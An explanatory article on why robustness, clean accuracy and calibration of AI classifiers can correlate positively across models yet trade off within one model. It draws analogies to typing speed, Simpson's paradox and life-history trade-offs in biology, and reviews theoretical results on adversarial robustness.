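# Robustness, accuracy and calibration: positive correlations across AI models and trade-offs within a single model

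## The pattern and the terms needed to describe it

Two good qualities can be positively correlated across a population even though each member must give up some of one to get more of the other. In a standard example, practised typists are both faster and more accurate than beginners, yet any one typist who speeds up makes more errors.

Faster typists tend to leave fewer errors. Dhakal, Feit and colleagues (2018), in *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes*, analysed 168,960 volunteers who each copied 15 sentences online. The fastest tenth, who typed more than about 78 words a minute, left errors in 0.71% of their text. The slowest tenth, who typed under 26 words a minute, left errors in 1.78%. Over the whole sample, speed had a weak but clearly negative correlation with uncorrected errors (−0.21). It had a stronger correlation with the share of keypresses used to delete mistakes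 (−0.36), though this is partly because deleting takes time.

Within one person, the relation is reversed. People make more errors when they choose to respond faster or follow an instruction to do so, as *Basics for sensorimotor information processing* explains, and typists in laboratory experiments show the same trade-off. *Simpson's paradox in psychological science* (Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues, 2013) reports both relations for speed and accuracy in general. Quicker people also tend to be more accurate, but each person becomes less accurate when going faster.

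Borsboom and Haslbeck (2024), in *Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories*, attribute the reversal to a third variable, typing ability, which makes people both faster and more accurate. Lundh (2023), in *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science*, credits the example to the psychologist Ellen Hamaker and adds that a typist's ability hardly changes over an afternoon, so it has little effect on the correlation within a single typist. Both correlations are correct. The correlation across typists helps to predict who will type well, while the correlation within one typist helps to predict what will happen if that typist hurries.

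A similar claim about AI models has two parts. The first is that, across many trained models, the more accurate ones are often also more robust (they keep working when something disturbs their inputs) or better calibrated (their confidence matches how often they are right). A correlation like this, where each data point is a different finished model, is a *cross-model correlation*. The second is that when developers change a single model or its training setup to improve one of these properties, the model often loses some of another. This loss is a *within-model trade-off*.

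### Accuracy and robustness

*Clean accuracy* is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies or answers correctly. A classifier that gives the right label to 9,500 of 10,000 unaltered photographs has a clean accuracy of 95%.

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, to make a model get it wrong. For instance, changing every pixel in a photograph of a cat by an amount too small for a person to notice can make a model label it a dog.

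The *perturbation budget*, which papers write as ε, is the largest alteration the attacker may make. For images the commonest rule limits the change to each colour value separately. If x is the original image and x′ the altered one, the rule is

‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

where the symbol on the left stands for the largest change to any single value. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so under a budget of 8/255 a red value of 100 may end up anywhere from 92 to 108. Another rule, the ℓ2 limit, caps the square root of the summed squared changes, so that the attacker may alter a few values a lot or many values a little. The numbers under the two rules are not comparable at sight. A small image with 3,072 colour values, each moved by the full 8/255, has an ℓ2 change of about 1.74, well beyond the ℓ2 budget of 0.5 that researchers commonly use for such images.

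*Robust accuracy* is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly when an attacker may alter each one within the budget. An input counts only if the model gets every permitted version of it right:

robust accuracy = share of test inputs x, with true label y, for which f(x′) = y for every permitted x′

Here f(x′) is the label the model gives to x′. For example, the most robust model on one public leaderboard classifies 93.6% of test images correctly when they are unmodified and 75.28% when an attacker can modify them within a budget of 8/255.

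Nobody can try every permitted alteration, so evaluators run a strong attack and count the inputs that the model still classifies correctly. The RobustBench leaderboard uses AutoAttack, a set of four attack methods. A better attack might break more inputs, so the measured figure is an upper limit on true robust accuracy. Robust accuracy also can never exceed clean accuracy, because the attacker may leave an input unchanged. A model with poor clean accuracy therefore cannot have high robust accuracy, and this limit alone can produce some positive correlation between the two.

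*Adversarial training* means training a model on attacked versions of its training inputs so that it learns to withstand attacks. At each training step, a program might alter the photograph of the cat until the current model mislabels it, then adjust the model to label the altered photograph a cat.

Both halves of the pattern appear in one survey, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026). It covers all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench and compares the clean accuracy of nearly every one with that of an ordinarily trained model of the same or a related architecture (the layout of the network). The models classify images from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small pictures in 10 and 100 classes, or from ImageNet, a larger collection in 1,000 classes.

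| Image collection and budget | Models | Mean clean accuracy, all models | Mean clean accuracy, ten most robust | Mean gap to ordinary models of matched architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | 98 | 87.49% | 93.65% | −7.59 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 limit of 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 93.80% | −3.50 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per value | 38 | 66.61% | 74.87% | −17.47 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per value | 30 | 73.12% | 77.94% | −8.52 points |

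In every row, the ten most robust models average higher clean accuracy than the whole group, and the adversarially trained models have lower clean accuracy than their ordinary counterparts. This second gap is only a rough measure of a within-model trade-off. For about half the models, Bunzel had to substitute a related architecture for the ordinary counterpart, and on CIFAR-100 the gap shrinks to 13.96 points among the ten models with an exact match. The ordinary models also come from other people's training runs, which used different recipes. A cleaner test would train the same network with and without adversarial training and keep everything else the same. The averages also don't explain why the ten most robust models are more accurate than the group. Larger networks, extra training data and later publication are all plausible reasons.

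People also call a model robust when it copes with fog, blur, a new camera or an unusual angle, but this is a different property from resisting deliberate attack. An attacker searches for the alteration that most harms one particular model, whereas natural conditions are not chosen to harm it. An ordinarily trained image classifier may keep much of its accuracy on blurred photographs but lose nearly all of it to an attacker with a budget of 8/255. Here, "robust accuracy" therefore means only accuracy under deliberate attack, and performance on naturally hard, corrupted or unfamiliar inputs is described in those terms.

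The pattern may appear in both kinds of robustness, but its strength in one cannot be inferred from its strength in the other. The survey *A.I. Robustness* (2022) describes several studies that found a trade-off between robustness and accuracy. It also describes work showing that accuracy on unfamiliar data rises strongly with accuracy on familiar data across a wide range of models. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) gives one reason for a trade-off even without an attacker. A model often gains accuracy from shortcuts that hold only in its training data, such as a link between cows and green fields. A method that discourages this shortcut may help the model recognize a cow on a beach but make it less accurate on the usual photographs, where the field was a useful clue.

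### Calibration

*Calibration* is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a model states 80% confidence in each of 1,000 answers and 800 are correct, it is well calibrated at that confidence level. If only 600 are correct, it is overconfident.

The most common summary is *expected calibration error*, or ECE, the average gap between confidence and accuracy after one has grouped the predictions into bins by confidence. Suppose there are n predictions. For each bin m, let nₘ be the number of predictions in it, accₘ the share of them that are correct, and confₘ their average confidence. Then

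ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |accₘ − confₘ|

Lower is better. Here is an invented case with 100 predictions and three bins of equal width:

| Confidence bin | Predictions | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | 20 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 30 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 2/3 to 1 | 50 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The ECE is 0.01 + 0.03 + 0.05 = 0.09. The formula uses the absolute value of each gap, so the slight underconfidence in the lowest bin adds to the total. If it had instead offset some of the overconfidence elsewhere, the result would have been 0.07, which is the model's average confidence (0.65) minus its accuracy (0.58).

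A low ECE does not make a model good. A model that gets 58% of its answers right and assigns 58% confidence to each one has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't help distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones. ECE also depends on the bins, because wide bins can hide errors that narrower ones would reveal, while very narrow bins contain few predictions and pick up noise.

Some studies use the *Brier score* instead, the mean squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes. For predictions that are simply right or wrong it is

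Brier score = (1/n) Σᵢ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to being right on prediction i, and oᵢ is 1 if it was right and 0 if not. Lower is again better, but the score mixes calibration with accuracy, so an improvement in it need not be an improvement in calibration.

### Three levels of comparison

"Across models" and "within a model" sound like a clean division. In practice people use the words loosely for at least three comparisons.

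The broadest comparison is between model families. A *model family* is a set of models that share an architecture and training recipe and differ mainly in size. Models from different families may differ in almost everything, including architecture, data, developer and year. A narrower comparison is between sizes within one family, for instance a version with one billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and one with seventy billion. The narrowest comparison keeps the architecture and size fixed and varies the training. A researcher might raise the budget in adversarial training, add a further stage of training, or compare checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in one run.

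The middle case, comparing model sizes within a family, is the most confusing. Each data point is a different finished model, so the comparison gives a cross-model correlation even though it stays within one family. Only a comparison of training settings or checkpoints can show a within-model trade-off.

A correlation may differ in sign or strength across the three levels. *A.I. Robustness* cites a study of 18 image classifiers in which architecture mattered more to robustness than size did, and models in the same family resembled each other. A plot of all the models in such a collection mostly reflects differences between families, so it would be a poor guide to what happens when a developer enlarges one model.

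Martin and Mahoney (2021), in *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, found a correlation among image classifiers that changed sign when they pooled groups of models, although they were studying neither robustness nor calibration. They analyzed about 150 models from a contest on predicting how well a network would perform on new data, and one of their predictors measured the scale of the network's weights. Among 54 models trained on pictures of house numbers, this measure tended to rise with model quality within groups of equal depth, where only training settings varied, but it fell with model quality when they pooled the depths. Some of the trends within groups fit the data poorly, and one group was a possible exception. Among the contest's other 96 models, trained on CIFAR-10, the measure rose with quality in the pooled data too. A reversal can therefore appear in one collection of models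 and not in another, even with the same measure and method of analysis.

### Simpson's paradox

Statisticians call reversals of this sort *Simpson's paradox*, in which an association in pooled data disappears or reverses inside the groups that make up the data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson’s Paradox* (2021) gives an example from early in the Covid-19 pandemic. The share of recorded cases that ended in death was higher in Italy than in China overall, but higher in China within every age group.

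Italy could have the lower fatality rate at every age and still have the higher rate overall, because a country's overall rate is an average of the rates in its age groups, weighted by the share of its cases in each group. For this to happen, a larger share of Italy's cases must have been among old people, for whom the disease was deadliest. Like ability in the typing example, age differs between the things being compared and affects the outcome.

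In its classical form, Simpson's paradox concerns counts of categories, such as patients who died or survived. Accuracy, robustness and calibration error are continuous quantities, so the name is used more loosely when a trend between them reverses. Kievit and colleagues note that the continuous version is often called Robinson's paradox. The name is often used even more loosely for AI models. In the Covid example, the pooled figures and the age-group figures describe the same cases, grouped differently. A typical survey of AI models has one data point for each finished model, while the evidence of a trade-off comes from a separate experiment in which somebody retrains a model. Regrouping the survey's points would not reveal that trade-off, just as one average speed and one error rate per volunteer cannot show what happens when a volunteer hurries.

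The pattern also has exceptions, and its cause is not established. The correlation across models is sometimes negative, with the more accurate models in a collection being worse calibrated. Trade-offs have exceptions too. Bunzel found two adversarially trained models with slightly higher clean accuracy than their ordinary counterparts, by 0.40 and 0.39 points. How general the pattern is, for which properties and at which level of comparison, is therefore an empirical question.

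## How a positive correlation and a trade-off can hold together

An invented example of nine image classifiers shows how both relations can hold at once. The developer of a model family with three sizes trains three versions of each size, using weak, medium and strong adversarial training, and measures each version's clean and robust accuracy. Each cell gives clean accuracy first and robust accuracy second, in percent.

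| Size | Weak | Medium | Strong | Mean for the size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 80, 40 | 78, 45 | 76, 50 | 78, 45 |
| Medium | 86, 50 | 84, 55 | 82, 60 | 84, 55 |
| Large | 92, 60 | 90, 65 | 88, 70 | 90, 65 |

Within each size, the developer loses 2 points of clean accuracy for every 5 points of robust accuracy gained. The three models of each size therefore lie on a straight line that slopes down, and the correlation between clean and robust accuracy is −1. At a given training setting, each step up in size adds 6 points of clean accuracy and 10 points of robust accuracy. Across all nine models, the correlation is about +0.71.

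A developer with a small network at (80, 40) needs a larger network to reach (86, 50), because adjusting the adversarial training is not enough. The positive correlation doesn't help a developer who already has the large network. Each of the six smaller models is worse on both properties than some large model, so the three large models make up the *Pareto frontier*, the set of models for which no available alternative is at least as good on every property and better on at least one. The correlation among these three models is −1, so choosing one with more of one property means accepting less of the other.

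### Splitting the covariance

The *covariance* of two quantities is the average product of their deviations from their means. It is positive when the two tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high while the other is low. Dividing it by both standard deviations gives the correlation, which has the same sign.

The law of total covariance splits this number into a part from inside the groups and a part from the differences between them:

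Cov(X, Y) = E[Cov(X, Y | G)] + Cov(E[X | G], E[Y | G])

Here X is clean accuracy, Y is robust accuracy, G is the size of the network, and E means "the average of". The first term on the right is the average covariance of X and Y among networks of the same size. The second is the covariance, across sizes, between the mean of X and the mean of Y at each size.

Within every size, the three models deviate from their size's mean by (+2, −5), (0, 0) and (−2, +5). The products are −10, 0 and −10, which average −6.67. The size means deviate from the overall mean of (84, 55) by (−6, −10), (0, 0) and (+6, +10), and these products average +40. The total is

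−6.67 + 40 = +33.33

The trade-off is still in the data, but the differences between sizes contribute six times as much, in the other direction.

Slopes combine in a similar way. The slope of a line that predicts robust accuracy from clean accuracy is their covariance divided by the variance of clean accuracy. The pooled slope is 33.33 / 26.67 = 1.25, the slope within a size is −2.5, and the slope through the size means is 1.67. The pooled slope is a weighted average of the other two. The weights are their shares of the variance in clean accuracy, of which 2.67 lies within sizes and 24 between them:

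0.1 × (−2.5) + 0.9 × 1.67 = 1.25

The trade-off is the steeper of the two relations, but it gets only a tenth of the weight in the pooled slope because the training settings change clean accuracy very little. A developer could wrongly conclude from the pooled slope that each extra point of clean accuracy brings 1.25 points of robust accuracy. But gaining that point by weakening the adversarial training would lower robust accuracy by 2.5 points. Some regression methods avoid this mistake by estimating separate slopes across models and within a model.

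The pooled correlation also depends on which of the nine models an analyst happens to have.

| Models included | Correlation |
|---|---|
| One size, all three settings | −1.00 |
| Small and medium sizes, all settings | +0.38 |
| All nine | +0.71 |
| All three sizes, medium setting only | +1.00 |

The pooled correlation can even change sign. Suppose the developer tries a range of training settings three times as wide, so that the small models score (84, 30), (78, 45) and (72, 60), and the other sizes spread out in the same way. The trade-off is still two points for five, and a larger network still helps as much as before. But the covariance within sizes grows ninefold, to −60, while the covariance between sizes stays at +40. The total is therefore −20, and the correlation is about −0.20.

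### Acquisition and allocation

Evolutionary biologists found the same puzzle in animals. In many populations, the individuals with the most offspring do not die soonest, even though food is limited and whatever an animal uses to raise young it cannot use to keep itself alive.

In 1986 the biologists Arie van Noordwijk and Gerdien de Jong offered an explanation in two steps. An individual first acquires an amount of resources, A. It then gives a fraction B to one trait, such as reproduction, and the rest to another, such as survival:

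first trait = B × A

second trait = (1 − B) × A

Biologists call this the Y model because a single supply of resources splits into two branches. Within any single individual, one trait gains exactly as much as the other loses. If A is 10 and B rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the first trait rises from 5 to 6 and the second falls from 5 to 4.

What happens across individuals follows from the law of total covariance. Suppose that A and B vary independently, with means a and b, and group the individuals by A. Among those with the same A, only B differs, so whatever one trait gains the other loses, and the covariance is −A² × Var(B). The average of A² over the population is a² + Var(A), which makes the within-group part −Var(B)·(a² + Var(A)). Between groups, the two traits average bA and (1 − b)A. These rise together as A rises, and their covariance is Var(A)·b(1 − b). Adding the two parts gives

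Cov = Var(A)·b(1 − b) − Var(B)·(a² + Var(A))

The sign is positive when the first term is the larger. Take a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 for acquisition, and an average split of one half:

| Standard deviation of B | Part from acquisition | Part from allocation | Covariance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | +1.00 | −0.26 | +0.74 | +0.59 |
| 0.15 | +1.00 | −2.34 | −1.34 | −0.40 |

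The sign changes when the standard deviation of B is about 0.098. *Relative flux trade-offs and optimization of metabolic network functionalities* gives an identity for checking the totals. Because the two traits add up to A, their covariance is half the difference between the variance of A and the sum of their variances. In the first row, each trait has a variance of 1.26, so the covariance is ½ × (4 − 2.52) = 0.74, as before.

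In *A shared mechanism of defense against predators and parasites*, Beckerman, de Roij and colleagues (2013) compare the model to a fork. A positive correlation between two traits suggests that most of the variation lies in the handle, which the traits share, while a negative one suggests that there is variation in the tines.

Biologists often shorten the condition to a rule of thumb. Pilakouta, Hanlon and Smiseth (2024) write in *Intraspecific Variation in Parental Care May Reflect Variation in Parental Quality* that correlations should be positive when variation in acquisition exceeds variation in allocation, and negative when the reverse holds. Taken literally, this rule compares an amount with a fraction, and it fails in the table, where the standard deviation of A is far larger than that of B in both rows but one covariance is negative. Dividing each standard deviation by its mean works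 well when the average split is even, as in the table, where A varies by 20% of its mean and B by 10% or 30%. This version can still fail when the average split is uneven. If the first trait takes 95% of resources on average and B has a standard deviation of 0.05, then B varies by only about 5% of its mean, but the covariance is −0.07. The second trait is so small that slight changes in the split outweigh the large differences in resources.

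For AI models, A corresponds to compute, data and better methods, and B corresponds to the training emphasis. Stronger adversarial training, for example, shifts the emphasis from clean accuracy towards robust accuracy. If a survey mixes small, old networks with large, recent ones, and most of their developers aimed for a similar balance, then A varies a lot, B varies little, and the survey will tend to show a positive correlation. A laboratory that trains one network at ten different perturbation budgets varies only B and, if there is a trade-off, will find a negative correlation. The sign of the correlation across models therefore depends on which models are sampled. Differences in A may be why the most robust models in Bunzel's survey were also more accurate than average.

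### What biologists found

Birds provide some of the clearest evidence, because researchers can add chicks to a nest and see whether the parents survive the year. *No evidence for a trade-off between reproduction and survival in a meta-analysis* (Winder, Simons and Burke, 2025) compared 58 results from such experiments with 20 from observational studies of natural differences in clutch size (the number of eggs a bird lays). Birds that naturally laid larger clutches survived better, but birds that had to raise enlarged broods survived worse. With clutch size measured as a proportional increase, the effect on the log odds of survival was +0.39 in the observational studies and −0.27 in the experiments, and both confidence intervals narrowly excluded zero. With clutch size measured in eggs, neither effect was distinguishable from zero, but the difference between them was still clear.

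Winder and colleagues attribute the positive relation to differences in quality, since some birds are in better condition or live in better places. They also mention a rival explanation, that birds may lay fewer eggs in the year before they die because their health is already failing. Adding chicks is also not quite the same as changing how a bird divides its resources. It can force parents beyond any effort they would choose, and the harm to survival was largest in species with small clutches, where one more chick adds the most work. When they projected the average effect over a lifetime, it was too small to explain why birds do not lay more eggs.

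Between species, the correlation is negative again. Species that reproduce fast tend to live short lives, and this trade-off is strong. Birds thus show a negative relation between species, a positive one between individuals of a species, and a negative one when an experimenter changes the brood. A broader comparison therefore doesn't always give a more positive correlation. Species differ enormously in how they divide their resources, so allocation can determine the sign between species even when acquisition determines it within each species.

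A more direct way to test the Y model is to control what each individual acquires. Richardson and Smiseth (2018), in *Effects of variation in resource acquisition during different stages*, did this with 187 female burying beetles, which raise their larvae on small animal carcasses. They varied the females' food at three stages of life. At the last stage, each female received a mouse carcass of either 3–8 or 23–28 grams. Larger broods had larvae that were lighter on average, as a trade-off would predict, but this relation was detectable only when the analysis accounted for the differences in food.

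However, this trade-off appeared only on the small carcasses. On the large ones, 90 of 106 broods left before they had eaten all the food, so a mother could have more larvae without making each one smaller. Two other expected trade-offs, between the number and size of eggs and between the mass of a brood and its mother's lifespan, did not appear whether or not the analysis included information about food. Variation in resources can therefore hide a trade-off, but it does not explain every case in which an expected trade-off fails to appear.

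With the Y model, one can attribute a positive correlation to greater variation in acquisition and a negative one to greater variation in allocation. Unless somebody measures or controls acquisition or allocation, the explanation fits any result.

A recent study of male killifish, which live for only a few months, found that reproductive success early in life was positively correlated with lifespan, but later success was not. In *Early-life reproductive success predicts lifespan*, Cattelan and Valenzano (2026) fertilized eggs with sperm from the same males at 9, 15 and 20 weeks of age and counted the embryos that survived. At 9 weeks, a rise of 50 percentage points in embryo survival predicted a lifespan about 17% longer. At 15 and 20 weeks, embryo survival no longer predicted lifespan. By 15 weeks 15% of the males had died, and by 20 weeks 40% had. Those of poorer quality had probably died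 first, so the remaining males differed less. Ageing had also worsened the survivors' results.

Cattelan and Valenzano found the same pattern in a simulation where individual quality improves both reproduction and lifespan, so quality alone could produce it. But they did not change how much any male bred, so the study cannot show whether extra breeding would have shortened a particular male's life. The correlation also disappeared with age. A leaderboard that lists only the best models may lose a correlation in the same way, because it leaves out the weak models that would have differed most from the rest.

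Pilakouta and colleagues tried to distinguish acquisition from allocation without controlling either. They observed burying beetles caring for their young and, as a third measurement, recorded how long the parents lived afterwards. If parents differ mainly in how they divide effort within one brood, those that do more of one kind of care should do less of another. If they differ in how much they save for later broods, parents that do more of one kind of care should also do more of the others, but die sooner. If they differ mainly in resources, parents that do more of every kind of care should also live longer.

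The results gave modest support to the last of these. Parents that stayed with their brood for longer also lived longer afterwards, and single parents that fed or tended their larvae more also did more to guard the brood and maintain the carcass. However, the amount of care observers counted in a half-hour session had no detectable relation to lifespan. A similar approach could help with AI models. A positive correlation between clean and robust accuracy might mean that some developers had more resources or gave up something nobody measured, such as speed.

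Genetic evidence also shows little sign of a general trade-off between individuals. Chang, Moiron and colleagues (2024), in *What is the meta‐analytic evidence for life‐history trade‐offs at the genetic level?*, collected 543 genetic correlations between survival and other traits, such as growth and fertility, from 37 species. A genetic correlation indicates whether genetic differences that raise one trait also tend to raise the other. The average was slightly positive (0.19, on a scale that nearly matches ordinary correlations when values are small). But the results varied so much that a similar new study could plausibly find a correlation anywhere from about −0.76 to +0.88. Most of the estimates came from laboratories, where animals usually eat as much as they like and so may not have to divide limited food between survival and other traits.

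Studies of mice show both outcomes. *Selective Breeding for Voluntary Wheel-Running Behavior in Mice* found few negative correlations between such traits in individual laboratory mice, and no significant relation between lifespan and lifetime reproductive success. *Evidence for Environment‐Specific Pace‐of‐Life Syndromes* found that females that reproduced faster died earlier, even though no predators were present.

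### When allocation depends on acquisition

The covariance formula assumes that A and B are independent. In *How much energetic trade‐offs limit selection?*, Douhard, Douhard and colleagues (2021) call this assumption too restrictive for the range of strategies that species use. An animal that finds more food may use all of the extra for offspring, or store it, so how it divides its resources changes with how much it has.

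Developers of AI models probably do something similar. A company with a very large network may care most about clean accuracy because its customers notice it, while a university group with a small network may be studying robustness. These choices can distort the slope in a survey that includes only one model of each size, as the nine invented models illustrate. If developers of larger networks use stronger adversarial training, the survey contains (80, 40), (84, 55) and (88, 70), and the slope is 3.75. If they use weaker adversarial training, it contains (76, 50), (84, 55) and (92, 60), and the slope is 0.63. The slope at a fixed training setting is 1.67, so the first survey overstates the benefit of size for robustness and the second understates it.

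With the wider range of training settings, the correlation can also change sign. Suppose the smallest network gets the strongest adversarial training and the largest gets the weakest. The three models are then (72, 60), (84, 55) and (96, 50), and the correlation is −1. Someone who saw only these models might conclude that larger networks are less robust, although a larger network is more robust at any given setting. An analyst would need to know each model's training setting as well as its size to discover this.

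Chang and colleagues point out that two traits can be positively correlated even when they compete for the same resources, because the extra resources for both may come from a third trait that nobody measured. Suppose one individual divides 12 units among three traits as 3, 3 and 6, and another divides them as 5, 5 and 2. The first two traits rise together although the total is the same. Dividing resources in stages can also produce a positive correlation. An individual may first decide how much to put into reproduction as a whole and only then divide that amount between the number and the size of its young. If individuals differ mostly in the first decision, number and size will rise together.

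### Where the analogy is weak

The Y model has one budget, and each unit goes to one trait or the other. Clean and robust accuracy have no such common unit. In the nine-model example, the large networks' two scores add up to 152, 155 and 158 under weak, medium and strong adversarial training, so their sum is not fixed. Each increase in training strength lowers clean accuracy by two points and raises robust accuracy by five, but that rate comes only from the invented numbers. Clean accuracy also counts every input that robust accuracy counts, whereas neither trait in the Y model contains the other.

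Calibration fits the analogy even less well. A developer can rescale a finished classifier's confidence to better match how often it is right, without changing which label ranks first, so accuracy stays the same. A careless training recipe can also make a classifier both less accurate and worse calibrated. In the Y model, this could only mean that the classifier had acquired less, even if the developer had used the same computer and data.

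In the Y model, A is a single quantity, and increasing it helps both traits in proportion to their shares. AI models draw on several resources, which can affect the two properties differently. More data might raise both clean and robust accuracy, whereas a new attack method might make adversarial training more effective without changing clean accuracy. If a survey covers models that differ in a resource that helps only one property, it may show no correlation, or one that depends on what else changed at the same time.

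Even for animals, food is not always the limit. Breeders have made chickens grow almost five times as fast in less than half a century, and farm animals generally have plenty to eat. Douhard and colleagues found little evidence that more productive animals use less energy to maintain their bodies. Animals bred to need less feed per unit of product generally did use less energy on maintenance, but this did not reduce their survival or later reproduction. Negative genetic correlations between productivity and health or fertility are nevertheless common in livestock. One possible reason is that time limits production even when food does not, as with a hen under normal daylight, which cannot lay more than one egg a day however much she eats.

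A trade-off in an AI model may likewise have a cause that extra compute does not remove. If the network is too small to represent a rule that is both accurate and robust, a larger one may remove the trade-off. If there is too little training data to learn such a rule, more data may help. But if no such rule exists for the task, the trade-off will remain however large the network is and however much data it is trained on.

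## Proofs that robustness can cost a classifier accuracy, and their limits

Theorists have designed tasks and proved that no classifier can have both very high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy on them. They disagree about whether recognizing real photographs is such a task.

### One reliable feature and many weak ones

The best-known proof comes from Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. Their task has two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and each input is a list of d + 1 numbers, called features:

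first feature = y with probability p, and −y otherwise

each of the other d features = ηy + random noise with a standard deviation of 1

With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the first feature alone gives the right class 95% of the time. Each of the other 10,000 features is weak, and its sign is right only 51.2% of the time. But averaging them reduces the noise to a standard deviation of 0.01, so the average lies about three standard deviations on the correct side of zero and its sign is right 99.87% of the time. An ordinary learner will therefore rely on the weak features.

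Suppose an attacker may change each feature by up to ε = 2η = 0.06. This is far too little to turn a first feature of +1 into −1, but it is enough to shift the mean of every weak feature from +0.03 to −0.03. The weak features then have the same distribution they would have if the input came from the other class, and the accuracy of the classifier that averages them falls from 99.87% to 0.13%.

A cleverer classifier cannot escape this. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has, against an attacker with ε ≥ 2η,

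robust accuracy ≤ p/(1 − p) × δ

With p = 0.95 the factor is 19, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy (δ = 0.01) has a robust accuracy of at most 19%. The limit rises to 76% at 96% clean accuracy and to 95% at 95% clean accuracy. A classifier that uses only the first feature reaches that last limit, scoring 95% on both measures.

The reason is how the classifier handles inputs where the first feature and the weak features point to different classes. This happens in about 5% of unaltered inputs, and the weak features are then right. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can be wrong on only 1% of all inputs, which equals a fifth of these disagreements, so it must follow the weak features in at least four fifths of them. After the attack, the features disagree in 95% of inputs, but now the first feature is right. The classifier cannot distinguish these inputs from the natural disagreements,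 so it still follows the weak features at least four fifths of the time. It is therefore right on at most a fifth of the 95%, which is 19%.

More data would not help, because the limit applies even to a classifier whose designer knows the distribution exactly, including the *Bayes classifier*, which has the lowest possible clean error. Adversarial training does improve robustness. For a standard type of linear classifier, Tsipras and colleagues proved that ordinary training gives clean accuracy above 99% and robust accuracy below 1%, while adversarial training gives p for both. With p = 0.95, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by between 4 and 5 points and raises robust accuracy by at least 94 points.

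The theorem still allows a positive correlation across models. For example, several classifiers might use only the first feature but misread it at random, some more often than others. Each would have equal clean and robust accuracy, say 70%, 80% or 90%. The two can rise together until they reach 95%, and a gain in clean accuracy must reduce the highest possible robust accuracy only above that point.

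### Natural error and boundary error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a classifier's failures under attack into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Robust error is 100% minus robust accuracy, and natural error is 100% minus clean accuracy. Boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but that the attacker can push across the decision boundary, where the classifier's answer changes. For the leaderboard model with 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy, natural error is 6.4%, boundary error is 18.32% and robust error is 24.72%.

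This equation holds for every classifier, including one with no natural or boundary error, so it doesn't prove that accuracy and robustness conflict. If a developer lowers natural error and boundary error stays the same, robust error falls too. Accuracy and robustness conflict only if lowering either natural or boundary error raises the other, and showing that requires a separate argument.

Zhang and colleagues made such an argument with an example. They spread inputs evenly along a line from 0 to 1 and divided the line into stripes of width ε with alternating labels. A classifier that labels every stripe correctly has a natural error of 0, but every input is within ε of a stripe with the other label, so its boundary error is 100%. A classifier that always predicts "positive" has no decision boundary, so its boundary error is 0. Its natural and robust errors are both 50%, and 50% is the lowest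 robust error possible for this task.

They also turned the equation into a training method, TRADES, which many later experiments use. It adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss whenever the model's output on an attacked input differs from its output on the original. The developer chooses the penalty's weight. In the stripe example, a very small weight leads to the first classifier and a very large weight leads to the second.

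### How far apart real images are

The stripe example depends on the two classes being right next to each other. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, tested whether classes of real images are this close. For four collections, they measured the smallest distance between any two images of different classes. Distance here means the largest difference in any single colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker can move an image from either class towards the other, so a robust boundary fits between them only if the distance is at least twice the attacker's budget.

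| Collection | Usual budget | Twice the budget | Smallest distance within training set | Smallest distance from test to training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

All four datasets pass, although Yang and colleagues first had to exclude a few duplicated or very noisy images, including three of the 73,257 training images in SVHN.

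They then proved that separation is enough for a classifier to reach 100% clean and robust accuracy. Suppose the classes are more than 2r apart and a classifier assigns each input to the nearest class. If an attacker moves an image of a cat by at most r, the image is still within r of the cat class. It is more than r from every other class, because it began more than 2r away, so the classifier still labels it correctly.

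Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off in image classification is not intrinsic. In the task that Tsipras and colleagues designed, the noise makes the classes overlap, and the attacker can shift each weak feature by the whole distance between its class means. In the image datasets, the largest change the attacker can make is less than half the distance between the closest images of different classes.

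However, the proof needs a gap between all possible images of different classes, which a finite sample cannot establish. In high dimensions, even samples from overlapping classes can lie far apart. In a sample of 50,000 inputs from the task with 10,000 weak features, any two inputs will differ a lot in at least one feature by chance, so the closest pair from different classes will typically be more than 4 apart. This is over 30 times the 0.12 that separation requires, even though the theorem rules out a classifier that is both highly accurate and robust for this task.

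Yang and colleagues acknowledged that their measurements do not imply that a classifier could be perfectly accurate and robust on the underlying distribution. They argued that images close to another class must at least be rare, since none turned up in the test sets. But the calculation above weakens this argument, because an attacker can exploit overlap between the classes even if no two sampled inputs are close. The measurements do show that benchmark images from different classes are far enough apart for a robust boundary to separate them.

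According to *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024), robustness is also harder to achieve when the data distribution is uncertain, for example when similar inputs can have different labels.

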